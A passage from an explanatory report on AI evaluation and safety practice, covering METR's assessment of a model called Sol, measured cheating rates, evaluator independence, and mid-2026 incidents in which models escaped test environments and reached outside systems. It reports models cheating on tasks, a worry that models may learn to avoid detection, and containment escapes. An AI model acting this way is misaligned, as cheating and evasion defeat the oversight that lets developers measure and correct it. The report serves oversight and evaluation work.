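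METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest estimate. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, as was the case for many of the copied passes on SWE-Bench Pro. The lowest estimate could therefore understate the model's ability, so it isn't the cautious choice for a safety assessment. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval. The highest estimate is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

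METR considered none of the three numbers robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. It judged from these that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This judgment did not cover the lower High threshold, so OpenAI needed other evidence for its conclusion that Sol was below High.

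In its system card, OpenAI reports that METR found an unusually high rate of cheating and did not consider the measurement robust. OpenAI's summary links to METR's report but leaves out the three estimates. The company suggests that the cheating may come from training the model to be more persistent.

How often a model cheats also depends on the environment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Sol tried to cheat in 12% of its attempts at the institute's cyber tasks, and GPT-5.5 in 15%. METR notes that the prompt and the wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

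METR was somewhat reassured because OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that the model had learned during training to avoid detection.

METR's evaluation was also not fully independent. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post because METR had seen confidential information. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

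OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, after cheating had made a major external measurement unusable and evaluators had to rely on other evidence. This comes close to a case of an audit finding affecting a release decision, but there is no sign that OpenAI delayed or restricted the model because of the finding. No developer appears to have stated publicly that a grader audit alone led it to release, delay or withhold a model, though such cases may exist, since system cards only summarise what a company considered internally.

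### Pauses after containment failures

Faults in test environments have had more visible consequences than faults in graders. In mid-2026, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their intended environments and reached outside systems. Some of the evaluations had been set up incorrectly. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that OpenAI paused Astra's training after one such incident, even though other models had caused it.

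Anthropic announced in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Both could cause harm while running, so correcting the scores afterwards would not have been enough.

In September OpenAI proposed safety cases for training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Developers already make them for finished models. For a training run, the evidence could include an audit of whether the model can escape its environments and whether the environments' verifiers would reward it for trying.
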